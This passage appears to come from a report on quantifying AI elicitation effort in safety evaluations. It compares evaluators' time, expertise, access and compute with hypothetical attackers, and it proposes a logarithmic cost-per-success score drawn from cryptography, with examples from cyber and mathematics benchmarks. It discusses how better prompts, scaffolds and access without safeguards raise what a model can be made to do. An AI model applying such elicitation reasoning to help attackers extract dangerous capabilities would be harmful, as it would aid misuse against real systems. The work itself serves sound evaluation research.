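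The score can also depend on whether it measures spent or required effort. Someone who wants to repeat the best result pays for one run, about $26,000 or $19,000. ARC Prize ran all six levels to find the best one, which cost about $240,000 in total on the Standard harness and $118,000 on the adapter. The larger sum is close to the €200,000 limit for specialised computing. If that spending counted as bespoke, the spent effort on the Standard harness would score 10, the same as the adapter.

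Reuse is simpler. ARC Prize's testing code is open source and covers both harnesses, so a proficient person could probably set up either one within a day. Each result then scores 1 for time, 2 for expertise and 3 for compute, a total of 6. Changing the weights can't separate the two results, because they are at the same level on every factor.

Points alone therefore wouldn't have prevented the most common misreading of the result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with 62.7%. Only the written record of methods, which names the harness, would have shown the mismatch.

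ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. The model built its own tools for each game, including a program to find routes through a maze with moving guards. An evaluator should give points for the sandbox that made this possible, but not for the programs, since no person had to write them. As models get better at building their own scaffolds, the tools factor will probably become a weaker measure of the evaluators' effort.

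### One total or a profile

An evaluator can add the five scores or report them side by side as a profile. The web server example from the start shows the difference. Suppose the company repeats its test with an elicitation specialist and a security researcher, using a version of the model without safeguards. They spend six person-days and $500 and again get a null result. The criminal group has one programmer, generously counted as an expert, with two months and $20,000. The independent researcher succeeded after ten days and $2,000.

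| Factor | New test (spent) | Criminal group (assumed) | Researcher's success (required) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge of the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute and tools | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 9 |

The null result is less reassuring than the totals suggest. The new test's total is higher than the criminal group's, but the profile shows that the group has far more time and money than the evaluators used. The evaluators' special access may make up for some of this, because they lost no days to refusals. But access without safeguards doesn't replace the weeks the programmer could spend on a scaffold, and in this example the attack required a better scaffold.

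The profile gives a firmer answer about the researcher's success. That success required no more than the criminal group's level on any factor, so the group could repeat it however the factors are weighted.

The case for a total is that many comparisons aren't so clear. When the evaluators are ahead on two factors and behind on two others, as in the new test, somebody still has to decide how they compare overall. A regulator that wants a minimum level of effort, or a developer comparing fifty evaluations, needs a way to rank them. Readers of a profile will also combine the factors in their heads, using weights they never state. A published total at least lets others see the weights and argue about them.

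Those reasons suit a certification scheme, where a body maintains the table and settles disputes. AI elicitation has no such body yet, and the most important question is whether the evaluators matched a particular kind of attacker. Developers already promise to do this. The assessors in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* wanted to know how much compute one developer used for fine-tuning, and a points total would have hidden that figure. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on who should answer for AI used in cyberattacks, argues that a developer should publish its capability results as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions, so that others know what it did and did not test.

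For now, the profile is the better choice, with the record of methods beside it. The new test on the web server attack could be reported in a few lines:

- **Result:** null, spent effort, October 2026.
- **Time:** six person-days over three days.
- **Expertise:** one elicitation specialist and one security researcher.
- **Knowledge and access:** public documentation, and a version without safeguards lent under contract.
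- **Compute and tools:** $500, with a public scaffold.
- **Methods:** prompting and repeated attempts only. The success rate on positive controls is unknown.

A company worried about the criminal group would see from the last line that nobody had tried to improve the scaffold.

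## Expressing elicitation effort as one logarithmic number

A profile is useful when elicitation combines weeks of work, rare skills and special access. But sometimes the method is settled and all that remains is to run the model until it succeeds. The effort is then almost entirely computation, as it is when breaking a cipher, so one number is enough to describe it.

### Cost per success

Suppose each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, someone who keeps trying needs 1/p of them on average, so

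expected cost per success = C / p

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Cost-of-Pass* to compare the value for money of different models. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, recommends it for security evaluations in *When Success Rates Mislead*. In one of Irregular's tests, each run cost $3.81 and the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, so the average cost of a success was $224. Almost any criminal could afford that, despite the low success rate.

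The base-2 logarithm of this cost, log2(C / p), is the counterpart of bits of security. Evaluators already use cost per success, but rating elicitation by the logarithm of that cost is not established practice. The next table gives an invented example.

| Prompt | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Expected tokens per success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2^20 | 1 in 1,024 | 2^20 × 2^10 = 2^30 | 30 bits |
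| Better | 2^20 | 1 in 16 | 2^20 × 2^4 = 2^24 | 24 bits |

The better prompt cuts the work per success by a factor of 64, or 6 bits. An attempt of 2^20 tokens, about a million, is realistic because Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives a budget of one million output tokens per attempt at an open mathematical problem. For a real example of a prompt's effect, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to tell its model Claude Fable 5.2 that it owns the code it is working on. With that sentence, the model merged duplicated code in about 75% of runs instead of under 10%. If each run takes the same work, the sentence cuts the work per success by at least 2.9 bits, although it changed a coding habit rather than revealing a hidden ability.

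If costs are in dollars, we can compare the score with an attacker's budget. The criminal group in the web server example has $20,000, or 14.3 bits. If a success costs $10,000 on average and each attempt is cheap, the group has an 86% chance of at least one success before the money runs out. If a success costs $40,000 on average, which is one bit above the budget, the chance is still 39%, so a one-bit margin is weak protection.

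### What belongs in the cost

The cost of a success has to include the failed runs. In another of Irregular's tests, the successful runs cost only $7.15 each, but the expected cost per success was $965 because most runs failed after using up their allowance. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and all thousand runs cost just under $20,000, a difference of 8.6 bits. The score also depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. The same runs produced several dozen other findings, so a finding of any kind cost only hundreds of dollars.

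It also depends on how long each attempt may last. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, cost per success first falls as the budget per attempt grows, then rises as more of the budget goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Judged by success rate, the longer attempts look six times as dangerous, but a success takes up to 167 million tokens (27.3 bits) instead of 40 million (25.3 bits). An attacker who can restart freely would do better with many short attempts, as long as each one has a 5% chance of success on every task. If the 5% comes from a few easy tasks, short attempts will never solve the others.

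Finally, someone has to recognise the successful answer. Testing a cipher key takes little computation and gives a definite result, but checking a chemical procedure may require an expert or a laboratory. If each answer costs $1 to generate and $50 to check, 1,024 attempts cost about $52,000 instead of $1,024, which adds 5.7 bits.

### Spreading the cost of discovery

The score of 24 bits leaves out the work of finding the better prompt. Suppose the search took 2^32 tokens of experiments, about 4.3 billion. Someone who then uses the prompt for n successes pays, on average,

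2^32 / n + 2^24 tokens per success

| Successes with the new prompt | Score including discovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0 bits |
| 4 | 30.0 bits |
| 16 | 28.1 bits |
| 256 | 25.0 bits |
| 4,096 | 24.1 bits |

For anyone who needs only one success, the original prompt takes less effort, at 30 bits. The search reduces total effort from the fifth success onward, and after a few thousand successes it adds little to the effort per success. Someone who gets the prompt found by the search from a public forum needs only 24 bits per success from the start. As with precomputation in cryptography, reporting the discovery effort and the effort per success separately is clearest.

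Discovery often takes human work, which token counts don't measure. An evaluator can work in dollars and add salaries, but a dollar total doesn't show whether the work needed a skill anyone can hire or one that only a few people have. Discovery costs are also easy to leave out. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, two outside users were the first to get a model, GPT-5.4 Pro, to solve one of Epoch AI's open problems. Epoch AI then repeated the result in its own scaffold, where three models could solve the problem at least some of the time. The cost of those later runs would not include what the two users spent to get the first solution.

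### The score after a null result

If every attempt fails, the failures still limit how high the success rate p could be. The chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses the fact that this is at most e^(−pN). Setting e^(−pN) to 0.05 gives pN ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/N.

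For N = 300, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a run of 300 failures would happen only about 5% of the time. With 2^20 tokens per attempt, a success must then take at least 2^20 × 100 tokens on average, which gives a lower bound of 26.6 bits.

The 300 attempts used 2^20 × 300 tokens, or 28.2 bits. For any large N, a null result supports a lower bound on required effort of a third of the tokens used, and raising that bound by one bit takes twice as many tokens. Below about 30 attempts, 3/N is too rough, so the evaluator should use the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

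But the claim holds only for the method tested. In the invented example, an evaluator using the original prompt would see 300 failures in a row about 75% of the time and could correctly report at least 26.6 bits for that prompt. Someone with the better prompt would need only 24 bits. Irregular treats a task with no successes as a likely limit of the model's capability, which seems too strong after a few hundred attempts with one prompt. Its advice that evaluators report how much they spent before giving up is more useful, because failure after $10,000 means much more than failure after $2.

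The method also includes how long each attempt runs. AISI found that the fewest tokens any tested agent needed rose from thousands for a task that takes a skilled person a minute to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Three hundred attempts that all stop too early are therefore weak evidence of what an attempt long enough to finish would achieve. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no plateau. The operator needed no special skill to get these gains.

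The attempts must also be independent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers within one run, but ended the run if another model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. An evaluator shouldn't count 999 such answers as N = 999, because each one builds on the last and many may repeat the same mistake.

### Applying the score to 68 open problems

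Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any conjectures, and it solved two.

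Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, divide $300 by the 3% success rate and get roughly $10,000 per solution. Counting the 66 failures at $300 each and the two successes at $218 and $247 gives a total of $20,265, or about $10,100 per solution.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent configurations. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved conjecture. This average includes spending on failed attempts and on solving the same conjectures again, so it does not represent the cost of an efficient search.

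| Conjecture | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| #1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

There were 14 successful attempts, which together cost $4,566, or about 2% of the total. The same tests therefore support several scores.

| What is divided | Cost | Score in dollars |
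|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run, by 2 conjectures solved | $10,100 | 13.3 bits |
| All attempts, by 5 conjectures solved | $44,000 | 15.4 bits |
| All attempts, by 14 successful attempts | $15,700 | 13.9 bits |
| Successful attempts only, by 14 | $326 | 8.3 bits |

The last row leaves out failures, which is a common mistake. The other rows measure different things, and only the benchmark run followed a fixed protocol. Epoch AI warns that the additional attempts are not a benchmark score, because budgets and configurations varied and some conjectures got more attempts than others.

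Even the benchmark figure needed a correction, because Astra's prices were not yet public and the software metered its spending at an older model's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that reached the $300 limit had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted a solution only if it cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of #1. Without that correction, the run cost about $37,000 for three solutions, or roughly $12,000 each.

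None of these averages describes a typical conjecture. Astra solved #74 for an average of $159 (7.3 bits) and #126 for $211 (7.7 bits). It solved none of the other 63 outside the table, so we can't estimate what solving any of them would cost. Astra attempted 56 of these two to five times each, and three failures, for example, rule out only success rates above 63%. Together, the 172 failures put the average success rate below about 1.7%, but a few of the 56 could have much higher rates.

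Requiring a Lean proof also increases the computing needed. Epoch AI mentions an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Someone who wanted only the ordinary proof might need far less computing.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. So twelve conjectures that Astra had failed to solve in the tests reported in September were solved within two months. The September null results remain correct for the model, scaffold and budgets Epoch AI used, but they were a poor guide to whether AI or people could soon solve the problems.

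### Repeated attempts at unequal tasks

An exhaustive search takes about as long for one AES-128 key as for another, but tasks for AI models vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 10% on a test. If its success rate is 10% on every task, 20 attempts at each will solve about 88% of them. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, 20 attempts at each will solve 10%, the same as one attempt. A score based on the average rate would be identical in both cases.

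When success rates are spread out towards zero, the share of unsolved tasks can fall surprisingly slowly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a power law for a common type of spread:

share unsolved after k attempts ≈ constant × k^(−α)

The smaller α is, the more very hard tasks there are. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that if all tasks are equally hard, each halving of the unsolved share takes the same number of extra attempts, whereas under the power law each halving multiplies the total number of attempts by 2^(1/α). For α = 0.5, the total quadruples, which adds two bits. Correlated attempts solve fewer tasks than independent ones, and the model may be unable to solve some tasks however often it tries.

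*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) says companies and regulators need to predict success after thousands of attempts from only a few, because repeated attempts can raise success rates to nearly 100%. But Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per task generally cannot determine the success rate after more than n attempts without further assumptions. Testing more tasks doesn't solve this. If half the tasks are still unsolved after 16 attempts each, the share still unsolved after 1,000 could, from that result alone, be anything from almost zero to half.

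Singh and Singh checked how much this matters using public data with 10,000 answers per task from two Llama 3 models. They calculated what an evaluator could have learned from only 16 attempts per task. The share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts would have been uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and test. The models are old, but the mathematical limit applies to any model.

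Success rates can also vary widely between tasks. On one set of school maths problems, the model solved one task in 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other task in more than 20%, so the hard task would take about 770 attempts on average and the others fewer than five. On a set of programming problems, 87 of 140 tasks had no success in 10,000 attempts. By the 3/N rule, each of those tasks has a success rate below 0.03%, so a success would take at least 11.7 bits more effort than a single attempt, but the rule can't establish whether any of the rates is above zero.

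An evaluator should therefore score each task separately and report how many tasks had no success. Erol and colleagues also calculate a cost for each problem before averaging. One impossible problem would make the average infinite, so they cap each cost at the price of hiring a human expert. The cap makes sense for misuse, because an attacker who can hire someone for $5,000 has no reason to spend $50,000 on a model. But a capped score measures the cost of the attacker's cheapest option, so it may not measure the model.

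### How far the comparison with ciphers holds

Someone attacking a cipher knows that trying every key will find the right one, which puts an upper limit on the effort required. An evaluator has no such limit, because the model may lack the capability altogether. In that case the effort per success is infinite. Further failures can only raise the lower bound on that effort, and no number of them can show whether the capability is rare or absent.

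The score also has no agreed unit. A token costs more from a large model than from a small one, and dollar prices change. If the price of a success falls from $500 to $50 in a year, the score drops by 3.3 bits even if the model is the same. Irregular suggests reporting tokens alongside dollars for this reason. Cryptographers disagree about units too, but a 128-bit cipher has a large margin. A success that costs $10,000 is only one bit below a $20,000 budget, so a doubling of prices would use up the whole margin.

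Cryptographers can calculate the effort required for an attack that nobody could carry out, because they know the steps it takes, but evaluators have to estimate effort from observed success rates. A million failed attempts support a lower bound only 18.3 bits above the effort of one attempt, so a well-founded elicitation score can never be far above the effort somebody has actually made.

No proof links the difficulty of elicitation to a well-studied mathematical problem either, and the model soon changes. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks in 2 of 250 trials, while Claude Mythos Preview did so in 181. If each trial costs the same, the two model generations differ by 6.5 bits. The test ran without some of Firefox's protections, and nobody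 has independently repeated it.

Cryptographic estimates also depend on the best known attack. SIKE's rating collapsed when two researchers found a better one, much as an elicitation score falls when someone finds a better prompt. This is a good reason to state elicitation scores in the same form, such as "the best known method scores 24 bits, measured in tokens, as of October 2026", but not with the same confidence. Cryptographers have studied AES, an unchanged cipher, in public for more than two decades, whereas an elicitation score may come from one team that worked privately for a few weeks on a model that its developer will soon replace.

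Attackers may also build better scaffolds than the evaluators did, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) note in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. Irregular recommends a safety buffer to account for this, but nobody has measured how many bits the buffer should be.

The reply is strongest when elicitation succeeds. If a method reliably succeeds for $224, anyone who can use it needs at most $224 of effort, whatever else remains unknown.
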